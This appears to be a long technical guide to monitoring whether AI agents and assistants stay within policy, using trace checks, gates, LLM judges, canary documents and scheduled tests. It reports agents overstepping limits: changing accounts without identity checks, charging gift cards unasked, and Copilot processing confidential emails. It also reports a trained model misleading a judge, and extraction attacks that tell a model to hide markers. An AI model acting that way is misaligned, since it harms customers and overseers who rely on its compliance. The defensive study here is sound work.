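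Most of the faults were less clearly boundary violations. Cao and colleagues' published breakdowns for the airline cases total 178 errors. In 50 of these (28%), the agent took an action or made a decision that the policy did not allow. More than half of the 178 were false statements about the policy or the data. These can harm customers, but an agent can make them without exceeding its limits. The six-part standard also does not account for severity, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, so a misquoted baggage allowance disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised charge does.

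A few cases show faults in the benchmark instead. One simulated customer confirmed a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking. The agent got full marks, but it would have failed if it had made the booking. Such flaws are common enough that *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares several methods for finding airline tasks where the benchmark, not the agent, is at fault.

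*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then judge whether a trace follows them. For one airline trace, it produced 68 rules about output and 36 about the order of steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect benchmark score in 58 traces, and AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%).

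Because Sharma and colleagues do not sort the 48 traces by severity, the 83% figure does not show how many successes hid something serious. They do give counts for some types of violation across all 140 Claude traces, including the failures. Of the 723 violations, 449 (62%) were breaches of the same formality, in which the agent sent the customer a message in the same turn as a tool call. In 30 instances the agent did not re-check a record after changing it, and in 11 it did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. These lapses matter only if the change failed or the arithmetic was wrong. Another seven violations were subjective comments.

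In one of the perfect-score traces, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate flights, and it cancelled the right ones. AgentPex still flagged four messages sent together with tool calls, four phrases that were too opinionated or polite, and the lack of a final re-check. A manager would probably care only about the missing re-check.

But AgentPex also found seven cases in which another model, o4-mini, changed an account without the required identity check. These were real boundary violations, but o4-mini's benchmark scores were too similar to those of the other two models to reveal them. A team therefore needs to give each rule a severity when it writes the test, or it may overlook seven skipped identity checks among hundreds of breached formalities.

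### Detecting a check that never happened

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's assistant for an appointment and says they are a Gold member, which affects the price. Rabinovich and colleagues report that virtually all agents calculate the price without looking up the membership. If the patient really is a Gold member, the price and the database are both correct. Rabinovich and colleagues call this a near-miss, meaning the agent skipped a check but got the right result by luck.

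Whether a near-miss is a boundary violation depends on the wording of the policy. If the policy requires the agent to verify membership, skipping the check is a violation even when the patient is telling the truth. If the policy only limits the discount to Gold members, giving it to a real member without checking is not a violation. The team will want to know about the skipped check in either case, because the next patient may be lying.

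The cancellation test above can't detect a near-miss. It reads the reservation record itself, finds that the booking is recent and returns ALLOWED, even if the agent never opened the record. A second test has to search the trace for the lookup:

```
for each cancel_reservation(id) in a stored trace:
    if check(cancel_reservation(id)) returns ALLOWED
       and no earlier tool result shows the fact that allowed it:
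        flag NEAR_MISS
```

Rabinovich and colleagues automate this with guard code, small programs that a language model writes from the policy document. For each call in a finished trace that changes a record, their detector runs the corresponding guard code with the same arguments. Whenever the guard code looks something up, the detector searches earlier in the trace for a tool result that gave the agent the same information. If there is none, it flags the call.

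The search is the difficult part, because an agent can learn the same fact in several ways. For example, a list of all the customer's reservations shows the booking date, as does the single record. A search that accepts only the single record will wrongly flag agents that checked the list. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand to measure this. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all the labels. Search code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but only 35% to 41% of its flags were correct. A team that generates such code should therefore test it on labelled traces first.

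The researchers then ran six models 200 times each on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Near-misses occurred in 4% to 8.5% of all runs, and in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed something. The second range is more informative because an agent that changes nothing can't have a near-miss of this kind. In the most common near-miss, the agent moved a customer to a new flight without confirming that the flight was available. The benchmark lacked a tool for looking up a flight's status, so the researchers added one, and the rates might differ with the original tools. The hand-labelled runs came from only two of the six models, so the detector's accuracy on the other four is less certain.

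Models with more outright violations did not clearly have more near-misses, so a team can't estimate one from the other.

All of these rates are for models that companies have since replaced. Newer models score much higher on τ²-bench, but that may partly reflect familiarity with the tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 82% to 94% on most of the corrected benchmark but 28% to 61% on newly generated tasks of the same type.

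### When the agent cannot see the deciding fact

An agent that skips no lookups can still violate a policy when it can't see the fact that decides whether an action is allowed. Wu and Gong, who work at the software company Atlassian, call this a policy-invisible violation. In their main example, a user asks an assistant to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a "Team Reference Sheet" that only HR staff and managers may see. Neither the file's name nor the tool's response shows the restriction, so the assistant shares the file.

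The researchers wrote 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 similar but harmless ones, all set in an office with email and shared files. They tested five models and reviewed every trace by hand. Each model violated the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The instructions told the models to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised these counts. But a more cautious model would still have had to guess which files were restricted.

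Inspecting the outgoing text helped only a little. Wu and Gong tried a simple filter that looked for sums of money and words such as "salary" or "postmortem". Of the cases it blocked, 96% were violations, but it caught only 40% of all violations. Commercial filters are more sophisticated, but no filter that checks only the text can detect that a recipient left the company last month.

The researchers then built a checker called Sentinel, which has access to the organisation's records of who each person is, whether they are still active, and which audience each document is meant for. Before the agent sends, shares or deletes anything, Sentinel works out what would go to whom and tests the result against seven rules. One rule is that an HR-only document may go only to someone with an HR role. Sentinel also tracks what the agent has read during the session. If the agent reads a public brochure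 and a confidential financial report and then tries to email a summary of both to a partner, Sentinel blocks the email.

With complete records, Sentinel caught 267 of 304 violations and produced five false alarms in 599 traces. It missed 37, for several reasons:

- In 24 of them, the case was one of the designed risky ones, often involving an important email thread or information gathered over a long session. Sentinel did notice a problem in ten of these, but it asked for clarification instead of blocking the action, which the researchers counted as a miss.
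- The other 13 came from the supposedly harmless cases, where a model did something the designers had not expected.

These results are close to a best case because Wu and Gong wrote both the test cases and the rules. Real records also have gaps. In a separate simulation, Sentinel caught every violation when the records were complete, 87% when a random tenth of the people and documents were missing, and 52% when half were missing. When the researchers removed only the labels that separate internal from external people and documents, it caught 40%. For many companies, cleaning up these labels may therefore improve detection more than writing better rules.

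Sentinel would also miss the lease violation at the furniture company, because it lets an agent read any file and does not inspect the agent's replies. A simpler check for that case is a program that looks up a file's sensitivity label in the document store whenever the assistant reads the file, and flags the read if the label is "confidential". This check also fails if nobody labelled the letter.

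### What gates recover and what they block

A check that runs before an action and can stop it is often called a gate. The strongest case for gates comes from *Reason Less, Verify More*, the study in which 78% of the failures on the airline tasks were silent. With four hand-written gates, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0% when GPT-4o-mini was the agent, and from 61.2% to 71.6% with the stronger GPT-5.2. The researchers repeated the GPT-4o-mini experiment with three times as many runs and found almost the same gain, but they did not repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment.

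Gates are especially useful when a customer gives false information. In one task, the customer misstates the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled the request correctly in all 16 runs, while no set-up without gates did so in more than one of 16. The gate checks the booking record, so what the customer says doesn't affect the result.

Gates also block legitimate actions. A block counted as false if the reference solution includes the change the call would have made.

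| Gate | Calls blocked | Of these, legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible bookings | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Apply the baggage rules correctly | 42 | 40 |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

Of the 302 blocked calls, 60 (20%) were legitimate. This average is misleading because the cancellation gate blocked no legitimate calls, while almost every call the baggage gate blocked was legitimate. A team that measured only the overall gain in success would have missed this harm and kept the baggage gate, because the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain.

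Correctly blocking an action doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five times.

In the shop tasks, by contrast, the tools themselves refuse most forbidden changes and return an error, so the gates had no silent violations to prevent. Success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, largely because a bug in a gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. If a company can change the tool, it may do better to put the rule there, so that an agent that attempts a forbidden cancellation gets an error message instead of silently violating the policy.

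A gate also needs the right evidence. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested three gates that decided from a summary of the evidence and found no significant drop in forbidden changes. In the traces Im examined, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

Writing gates by hand takes time, so several groups have tried to generate them from the policy. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn each policy into candidate rules, then used ordinary code to find rules that could not work, which made up 37% of the candidates for the airline policy. One rule, generated from "authenticate the user before any action", blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. Another required the customer's confirmation before the agent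 could look up a flight's status.

After the repairs, violations fell from 66.3% of the agent's changes to 2.6%. The agent's success on the airline tasks improved even though it made far fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, which suggests that the gates were not blocking legitimate work.

To find faulty rules that look correct when read, Yu and colleagues replayed the rules on recorded runs in which the agent had worked without gates. One rule from an early trial would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs that had ended successfully. Any team with stored traces can do the same before turning a gate on, and catch a rule as bad as the baggage gate before it affects customers.

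### Rules in the prompt, in code or in a model's judgement

The easiest option is to put the rules in the prompt, the instructions the model receives. When Wu and Gong added general policy rules to the prompt, violations in the risky cases fell from 286 of 300 to 122. The effect varied a lot between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still breaking the policy in 25% of the cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. A prompt also doesn't detect violations. If the model ignores a rule, the trace looks the same as it would without the rule, so a team still needs another check to find out.

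That check can be code or a second language model acting as a judge. Where the relevant facts are in a database or a tool call, code has usually done better:

- In *OpenComputer* (2026), code agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 computer tasks and a judge on 95. The code could inspect the state of the software directly, while the judge had to infer it from screenshots.
- In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations that a grader using fixed rules had caught. It missed the same 12 when the researchers also gave it the full audit logs, even though it already had the grader's source code. The judge sometimes found excuses for the agent's behaviour.

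Im's study shows the same weakness with forbidden changes on τ²-bench. People reviewed 120 runs and confirmed 11 in which the agent had changed a record it should have left alone. A judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the set-up, because the conversations ended politely and seemed to have gone well. A stronger judge passed six. Given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

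A very simple piece of code caught all 11 by comparing whether a change had happened with whether it should have, but the benchmark supplied the correct answer. A live service has to work that out from its policy, as the cancellation test does. Im's result therefore shows how much judges miss, but code might not catch everything in practice.

Judges can also be consistent without being right. In Im's study, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a run twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of runs. Small changes in a policy's wording can also change the verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a judge marked a trace safe in three repeated runs, then marked it unsafe after the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning. A team that measures a judge's reliability only by repeating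 the same question would miss this sensitivity to wording.

Code has the opposite weakness of enforcing a rule even where the rule makes no sense. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule that required tools in a fixed order caught all 50 cases in which researchers had planted a wrong tool. It also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's own checker had passed. Those agents may have found another acceptable order.

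A judge can do better than code when the rule concerns the conversation. The airline's agent must offer certain options and get the customer's agreement before it acts, which can't be verified from the tool call alone. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a judge that reads the whole conversation before each change. It caught a high share of violations and blocked about half as many calls as checks based only on the tool call. The judge is slower, though: when Yu and colleagues rebuilt the system, their simulations took 74% longer on average, whereas their own code decided in microseconds.

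Judges are also unreliable when another model has an incentive to satisfy them. *PROBE* (2026) trained one model to provoke policy violations in another, with a judge deciding whether it had succeeded. For the rule against making changes without confirmation, the judge's count of violations rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a code check confirmed none of them. The code may have been too strict about what counts as a violation, but the complete lack of agreement suggests that the trained model had mostly learned to produce conversations that misled the judge.

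A team can use code to check every rule that can be decided from records, and have a judge review only the rest. It should measure the accuracy of the code and the judge separately, because accurate code can keep a combined figure high even when the judge is poor. Judges that read whole transcripts to look for unexpected problems, rather than to test one known rule, need a different kind of evaluation.

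### Rules that code cannot decide

Whether code can test a rule depends mostly on where the deciding facts are. Most of the rules below come from the studies above.

| Rule | Facts needed | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Never change the number of passengers | The tool call and the booking | Code |
| Share HR documents only with HR staff | The document's audience and the recipient's role | Code, if the records are complete |
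| Get explicit confirmation before a change | What the customer agreed to | A judge, or code if the customer presses a button |
| Refund insured customers only for illness or bad weather | The real reason for cancelling | A person, if the reason is in doubt |
| Give no subjective recommendations | The wording of the reply | A judge |
| Make exceptions where reasonable | What counts as reasonable | A person |

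The insurance rule shows how a single policy can need several kinds of check. The cancellation test above allows any insured customer to cancel, so it would pass a customer who cancels because they missed a meeting, even though the benchmark's insurance covers only health and weather. A judge could find the customer's reason in the conversation, but neither a judge nor code can tell from the conversation whether it is true. The company has to decide whether to accept the customer's word or ask for evidence. If it asks for a doctor's note, code can check that a note is on file, and a person can check its contents.

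Rules about information are also hard to check because a confidential figure that a user types into the chat has no file label to look up. To address this, Sentinel searches outgoing emails for specific sums and percentages from confidential documents, but the search misses a number if the agent rounds it.

Unwritten rules are the hardest to test. An experienced employee may know not to email a certain client on the day of a funeral, even if no one has written that into a policy. Cao and colleagues note that their method can't find violations of such norms.

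Companies can make some rules easier to test by changing how the agent works. In the case of the $69 upgrade, the customer agreed to a price in free text, so only a person or a judge could compare it with the charge. If the software had instead shown the customer a form with the exact amount and payment method, and stored both when the customer pressed "confirm", a program could have compared them with the actual charge and caught the $209 immediately. The same check would have caught a pattern that Cao and colleagues found twice in Kimi-K2-Thinking. The model offered customers a refund to a travel certificate and, when the system rejected the certificate, used their gift card without asking.

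A team should keep a list of the remaining rules that have no test. Otherwise a manager who sees a week without alerts may assume the system followed the whole policy, when the checks covered perhaps half of it.

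## Planting canary documents

A canary document is a planted file that no legitimate task requires, so any access to it, or any appearance of its content elsewhere, probably means that a person or a program has crossed a boundary. Canaries remove most of the judgement that ordinary access logs require. Lawyers, secretaries and backup programs, for example, all have good reasons to open the files in a legal folder, so most entries in its log are innocent and someone has to judge the rest. A team can plant a canary even if it has not turned its whole policy into precise checks.

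### From fake patient records to AI retrieval

Planting canary documents is a much older idea than AI assistants. Map-makers reportedly added invented towns to their maps to catch competitors who copied them. Cliff Stoll, hunting a hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, planted fake classified files with alarms attached. In February 2003, Augusto Paes de Barros suggested on a security mailing list that defenders could plant accounts and documents, which he called honeytokens, as well as decoy computers. Lance Spitzner (2003), replying in *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, welcomed the idea and proposed giving such documents obvious signatures.

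In an article published by Symantec (2003), Spitzner described how a hospital could add a record for an invented patient called John F. Kennedy to its database and get an alert when someone opens it. Hundreds of employees may use the database, but none of them treats that patient, so anyone who opens the record is probably browsing. He also described putting an invented credit card number in a customer database and setting a network monitor to alert the owner if the number turns up where it should not.

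Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, automated the creation of decoy documents. The decoys contained fake logins that the researchers monitored, and some also had a beacon, hidden code that contacts a server when someone opens the document. To test the logins, the researchers put decoys with names like "stolen passwords" on computers and posted access details on web forums. Twenty people visited in the first week, and five triggered an alarm. Some of the others may only have been curious, so the test does not reliably measure what share of attackers the decoys would catch.

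The tempting file names and beacons in this design don't carry over well to AI retrieval. A tempting name helps attract a thief looking for valuable files, but a search program picks passages that match the user's question. An assistant asked about a lease is unlikely to retrieve a file called "stolen passwords". Beacons are also unreliable. In small tests by Bowen and colleagues, the Word beacon usually worked in Microsoft Word but failed in Google Docs and OpenOffice, which were each tested once. Retrieval software typically extracts the text without opening the file in Word, so a beacon would probably send no signal.

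### What each kind of alert can reveal

An access alert fires when an account or program reads the canary. A content alert fires when the canary's text appears in an answer, an email or another output. Only an access alert could have revealed the lease violation, because everything in the answer was also in the open handbook.

Access alerts on the document store can miss an assistant's reads, because many assistants search an index that holds a copy of the documents. The store then records only the indexing program opening the canary, perhaps weeks before an assistant retrieves it. To detect later reads, the team has to look for the canary in the text that the retrieval step passes to the model.

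| Where the team looks | What a hit shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access log of the document store | An account or program opened the file | Reads from copies, and routes that leave no log entry |
| Text entering the model | The assistant received the canary, whichever copy it came from | Markers that other software removed or split up |
| Answers, emails and tool calls | The content went further than the assistant | Reads that the model does not repeat, and paraphrases |

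Microsoft's Copilot could at one point summarise a file without leaving the usual audit entry, so an alert based on that entry would not have fired. An alert that checks outputs for text unique to the canary might have, if the summary had repeated that text. Both kinds of alert are worth using because they miss violations for different reasons.

### How to plant one

The furniture company could protect its legal folder with a fake letter about repairs at a depot on Tarn Lane, a street that does not exist.

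1. **Choose the restricted area.** The company starts with a folder where a violation would do real harm. It saves the letter inside that folder and gives it the same permissions and sensitivity label as the real letters. If the canary had different permissions, an alert would reveal little about the real letters.

2. **Write a plausible document that no legitimate task needs.** The letter matches the others in length, layout and file name. It discusses leases, because employees ask about leases, but it contains no claims about the company's real buildings.

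3. **Add a unique marker.** *ContextLeak* (2025), which measures how much private material leaks from a model's input, uses several kinds: a string of 64 random hexadecimal digits, a false statement such as "The sun rises in the west", and a string of 16 rare word fragments. A made-up reference number looks more natural in a letter. The company searches its files to confirm that the number occurs nowhere else. Retrieval software often splits documents into passages, so the number should appear in every part of the letter. The name "Tarn Lane" is a useful second marker because it is more likely to survive a paraphrase.

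4. **Exclude known indexing and backup jobs.** Otherwise the nightly backup sets off an alert every night, and people learn to ignore it. The company excludes each job by its exact account and purpose. It must not exclude the job that builds the assistant's own index, since that job may be what carries the letters across the boundary.

5. **Connect the alert to a named person.** That person needs a deputy for holidays. The alert should explain that the file is a plant, identify the account that read it and link to the trace. An alert that rules out the known jobs also makes it less likely that someone will mistake the assistant's reading for an index update, as the company's lawyer did.

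6. **Confirm that it fires.** Someone opens the letter from a test account and checks that the named person receives the alert. They also send one of its passages through a test copy of the assistant, to make sure that the marker survives and the content alert works.

The company also needs a register of its canaries, with their locations, markers and owners. The register should be kept where no AI system can read it. If it is on an ordinary staff web page, the assistant can retrieve the page, set off false content alerts and show users which files are fake.

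An alert still needs investigation. Spitzner points out that a confused employee looking in the wrong place may have triggered it. With an assistant, a user could have opened the letter and pasted it into the chat, in which case the assistant never crossed the boundary.

### Marking every retrieved passage

An alternative to planting documents is to mark the text that an assistant retrieves. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CanaryRAG that does this. It is designed to catch people who try to copy a company's document collection by asking its assistant a long series of questions.

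CanaryRAG inserts random strings into the retrieved passages just before the model reads them. The strings have nothing to do with the question, so a model answering normally should leave them out. A model that someone has tricked into reproducing whole passages will tend to copy the strings too. The software holds back each piece of the answer until it has checked for the strings, and stops the answer if it finds one.

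An attacker who knows about the markers can tell the model to omit or disguise them. CanaryRAG therefore runs a second model at the same time and gives it the user's question with an instruction to reproduce the markers. If too few appear in the second model's output, the question probably contains an instruction to suppress them, and the software raises an alarm.

Xie and colleagues built three assistants with small open models and gave each a collection of 500 passages. Two published attack methods had up to 1,500 attempts each. On the medical assistant, the stronger attack recovered 97.4% of the passages without protection and 1.6% with CanaryRAG, even though the researchers let it continue after it had been caught. They measured the catch rate only on this assistant:

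| Attack | Answer check only | With the second model |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to avoid the markers | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Instruction to leave the markers out | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to disguise the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The false alarm rate on harmless questions was between 0.08% and 0.15% across the three assistants. At a company whose staff ask 10,000 questions a day, that would mean 8 to 15 false alarms. Xie and colleagues suggest blocking a user only after several alarms. At the highest measured rate, a harmless user has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing three or more in 100 questions, if the alarms are independent. Waiting for several alarms works against an attacker who needs hundreds of questions, but it could miss a silent violation that happens only once.

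The more serious limit is that CanaryRAG detects copying, not forbidden reading. It marks every passage, including those the assistant is allowed to use. If the assistant reads a confidential letter and gives the lease date in its own words, no marker appears. Xie and colleagues count such an answer as normal behaviour, and their low false alarm rate shows that normal answers rarely set off the system, so CanaryRAG would almost certainly miss the lease violation.

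If a company's software can recognise passages from restricted folders, withholding those passages would be better than marking only them. CanaryRAG also does not protect individual facts from targeted questions, because Xie and colleagues aim only to prevent the reconstruction of a whole collection.

### Hiding markers in documents

*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect when an employee or malicious software sends a company's documents to an outside AI service. Each marked document carries a hidden identifier. A filter checks for identifiers in the text going into the model, before the model reads it, instead of checking the answer.

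One version marks existing documents. It replaces some spaces with similar-looking ones, inserts characters with no visible width, and swaps Latin letters for Cyrillic letters that look the same. Each method encodes the full identifier, so the filter can read it even if only one method's marks survive. The other version uses the language model GPT-2 to write a new document whose word choices encode the identifier, then adds the invisible characters and Cyrillic letters.

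The researchers processed 100 documents per version in increasingly destructive ways and counted how often the filter recovered an identifier:

| What happened to the text first | Marked existing document | Generated document |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying and reformatting | 100% | 99% |
| Standard clean-up of unusual characters | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden characters | 0% | 97% |
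| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The filter found no valid identifier in 800 attempts on unmarked documents, and the identifiers are so long that a chance match is practically impossible. The false alarm rate in practice could still be higher, because an employee may have permission to send a marked document to an AI service. Raz and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

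Another test simulated an attack by ransomware that uses a language model to decide which files are worth holding for ransom. The simulated file share held 288 files, including two canaries with attractive names, such as one suggesting the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet. In one run with each version, the filter caught the attack before it encrypted anything. These runs show that the whole system can work, but there were too few to estimate a catch rate.

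Checking the model's input would suit the lease case much better than checking its answer. A filter between the furniture company's retrieval step and the model could detect the canary even if the answer showed no trace of it. Raz and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and splitting documents into passages might prevent detection. For example, their invisible characters spread one identifier across the whole text, so a single passage would contain only part of it.

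Inside its own systems, the company can probably manage with a visible reference number and a simple text search. Hidden markers are more useful once documents leave the company, or when it wants to mark real documents without visibly changing them. Outside the company, hidden markers work only if the AI service or a gateway carrying the traffic runs the filter. An intruder who runs a model on their own computer avoids the filter.

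### How likely a violation is to touch a canary

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for planted passwords and keys that also works for documents. Suppose a folder contains m real documents and k canaries, and the detector misses a share β of the canaries that someone touches. If an intruder picks one document at random, the chance of catching them is

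P = k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

With 10 canaries, 200 real documents and a detector that misses nothing, this gives 10 / 210, or about 5%. A single read will therefore probably go unnoticed. Over 50 independent reads, the chance of touching at least one canary is

1 − (200 / 210)⁵⁰ ≈ 91%.

If the detector misses 30% of touched canaries at random, the chance of detection over 50 reads falls to about 82%. But misses are often not random. If the assistant reads files by a route that isn't logged, an alert based on the log will miss all 50 reads.

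In Chauhan and Revankar's own tests, a program that searched the model's answers for planted credentials caught 30% of single-message attacks and raised no false alarms. In 50 artificial conversations where an attacker extracted secrets a little at a time, a detector based on planted credentials caught 6%. Their prototype also did not check tool calls, which they describe as a severe blind spot. An agent can email a document without quoting it in the chat, so a content alert has to check the text of emails too.

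The formula also assumes that every document is equally likely to be picked, but a search program ranks passages by how well they match the question. Suppose it returns the five best matches, and 50 employees ask when the warehouse lease ends. It may return the same five letters every time. If all ten canaries are about patents, the chance of touching one is close to zero, not 91%. But if one canary is among those five letters, the first search touches it.

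Chauhan and Revankar note a similar problem with passwords. If something in the context reveals which password is real, an attacker can avoid the fakes, and the fraction k / (m + k) does not apply. For documents, relevance can make the true chance that an assistant opens a canary much lower or much higher than the formula gives. A team should first work out which questions would lead an assistant into the restricted folder, because adding canaries on the wrong subject does not help.

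A team can measure how often searches bring up a canary. Bowen and colleagues proposed counting how often decoys appear in the top ten search results. The furniture company could take 60 real questions from its records and run them on a closed test copy of the index that includes the legal folder. If the canary comes up for 12 of them, it has a 20% chance of appearing per question. The chance that at least one of ten similar questions brings it up is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, provided the ten are as varied as the sample. Ten employees asking the same question would raise the chance little above that of one employee asking it.

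### When canaries fail

Some canaries are never retrieved. The Tarn Lane letter might discuss roof repairs when employees mostly ask about notice periods. The company can then rewrite the letter around the questions employees ask and measure again how often it is retrieved. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a more direct approach for auditing whether an AI service trains on its users' private documents. The auditor uploads a canary to their own account, writes a question to match it, and verifies that the service retrieved it. The furniture company could do this once in its test copy to confirm that the letter can be found, while scheduled boundary tests repeat such questions on the live system. Success with a matched question does not show that ordinary questions would find the letter, so the company still needs to count how often they do.

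Making a canary easier to find raises the risk that it misleads someone. If the fake letter gave a false end date for the real warehouse lease, the assistant might pass it on and an employee might miss the deadline for giving notice. A lawyer who is allowed to read the folder could make the same mistake. Bowen and colleagues therefore want decoys to be obvious to legitimate users but not to intruders, and *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011) examines trade-offs between these properties. The company should invent only details that nobody can act on. Tarn Lane does not exist, and the letter should contain no payment details or real deadlines. The folder's owners should know which file is fake. If the lawyers have their own assistant that is allowed to read the folder, it should skip the canary.

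A canary can also look fake. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that planted credentials made from templates are easy to spot because they lack details such as the organisation's own service names. It compared 32 template credentials with 32 tailored ones, using a formula rather than human judges to estimate whether a person would accept them. All of the tailored credentials passed, compared with 6% of the template ones. However, the formula gave higher scores to credentials with the same organisational details that the tailored method inserts. Tailoring canaries is sensible advice, but this test provides little evidence for it.

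Bowen and colleagues suggest a better test. Someone playing the intruder gets one canary and one randomly chosen real document, and has to pick the real one using only their contents. If the canary is perfect, that person is right only half the time. Canaries should also differ from one another, because anyone who finds one can use a sentence they all share to search for the rest. Whether a letter is authentic makes no difference to a search program, but an agent that chooses files by name might avoid one that is obviously a trap.

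The last failure is to treat a lack of alerts as proof that the boundary holds. Suppose the security team thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant is reading the legal folder. If the canary had only a 5% chance of catching such reading, a quarter without alerts lowers the team's estimate to about 29%. If it had a 91% chance, the estimate falls to about 4%. The team should therefore report the number of alerts together with how often the canary came up in the sample questions and when someone last confirmed that the alert works.

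These figures go out of date. A clean-up program may delete the letter, a new index may strip its reference number, or the named person may leave. The team should repeat the firing test after any change to the permissions, the index or the alert system, and measure the canary's reach again when employees start asking different questions. It should also replace a canary after an investigation, because by then the marker will be in emails and incident notes, where the assistant may find it without opening the legal folder.

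## Testing on a schedule whether a boundary still holds

In a scheduled boundary test, a program makes a harmless attempt at set intervals to do what the boundary should prevent, such as asking the assistant for an invented fact planted in a confidential email. If the assistant returns the fact, the boundary has failed. The team may then find out before an employee's question exposes a real secret, whereas logs and canary documents reveal a violation only after the assistant has committed one in ordinary use.

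An administrator who sees "blocked" on a settings page knows what someone told the software to do, but not whether the software does it. A supplier's update can also change the software's behavior overnight. A single test on the day a company turns a rule on is therefore not enough, as with the distributed systems that met a guarantee at first and later broke it.

### The Copilot label bug

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats they can open. A company can restrict what Copilot uses with a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a set of rules for what software may do with sensitive content. One such rule stops Copilot from using any email or file labelled "confidential", although the employee can still open it.

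In early 2026 customers found that this rule did not work in two mail folders, Sent Items and Drafts, where Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails. Microsoft's advisory of 3 February (CW1226324) gave a "code issue" as the cause, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders do not seem to have been affected. An employee who asked about a sent email got a competent summary of it and no error message.

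Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, 13 days before Microsoft logged it on 3 February. Microsoft then found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours, according to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. Few people noticed the advisory until the news site BleepingComputer wrote about it on 18 February. TechInformed (2026) reports that by 20 February the fix had reached most affected systems, and that Microsoft had not disclosed how many customers the bug affected.

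Accounts of when the bug began conflict. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* dates the behaviour to late January, while Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, says someone first identified it on 21 January. The confusion probably comes from Microsoft, which marked the issue as ongoing since 21 January a week after the advisory. The Stack could not establish whether that was the date of a faulty update or of the first complaints. Microsoft mentioned "reports of an issue" in its first alert, which suggests that customers noticed before it did.

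On either reading, the bug began no later than 21 January. It could not have begun before June 2025, because Microsoft (2025) announced that month as the first in which customers could try the blocking of labelled emails. That leaves a period of almost eight months in which it could have begun, and Microsoft 365 for IT Pros raises the possibility that it was there from the start. Nobody outside Microsoft can calculate the detection latency from these dates. The 28 days in The Stack's headline match the interval from 21 January to the first press report, which is not the detection latency.

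Microsoft told several outlets, including ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*), that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. The emails were the user's own, and Microsoft said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but it accepted that Copilot should have left out the protected content.

Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, calls this technically true but beside the point, because the policy limited what Copilot could process, not what the employee could read. Freestone works for Kiteworks, which sells separate controls for AI systems, but the objection doesn't depend on using its product. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros makes the same point even about the Drafts folder, where it considers exposure less serious.

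The reply is a reasonable answer about harm, which was probably smaller than if Copilot had shown the emails to a colleague, but Copilot still crossed a boundary. There may have been some harm too. Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and responses, as CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* points out, so a summary could have left a second copy of a confidential email's content outside the email. An employee could also have pasted the summary into an unlabelled document.

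A settings page is weak evidence that a boundary still holds. The customers' policies were intact before, during and after the bug, so an auditor who inspected them at any point would have found nothing wrong.

Some customers noticed the bug and told Microsoft, so Freestone's further claim that customers had no independent way of knowing goes too far. They could not have prevented the bug, though. In *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*, Banerjee (2026) asked on Microsoft's forum how vulnerable the protections were, and a volunteer moderator replied that nothing can protect a customer's data from changes in the supplier's code. Customers can still test whether the code does what it should.

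### A test that would have found it

The Microsoft 365 for IT Pros article describes a simple version of such a test. Its author sent a message labelled "confidential" about an invented Project Bunny, then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the content. Microsoft listed the author's organisation as affected, but the author had noticed nothing until a reader left a comment. The fix had arrived by the time of the test.

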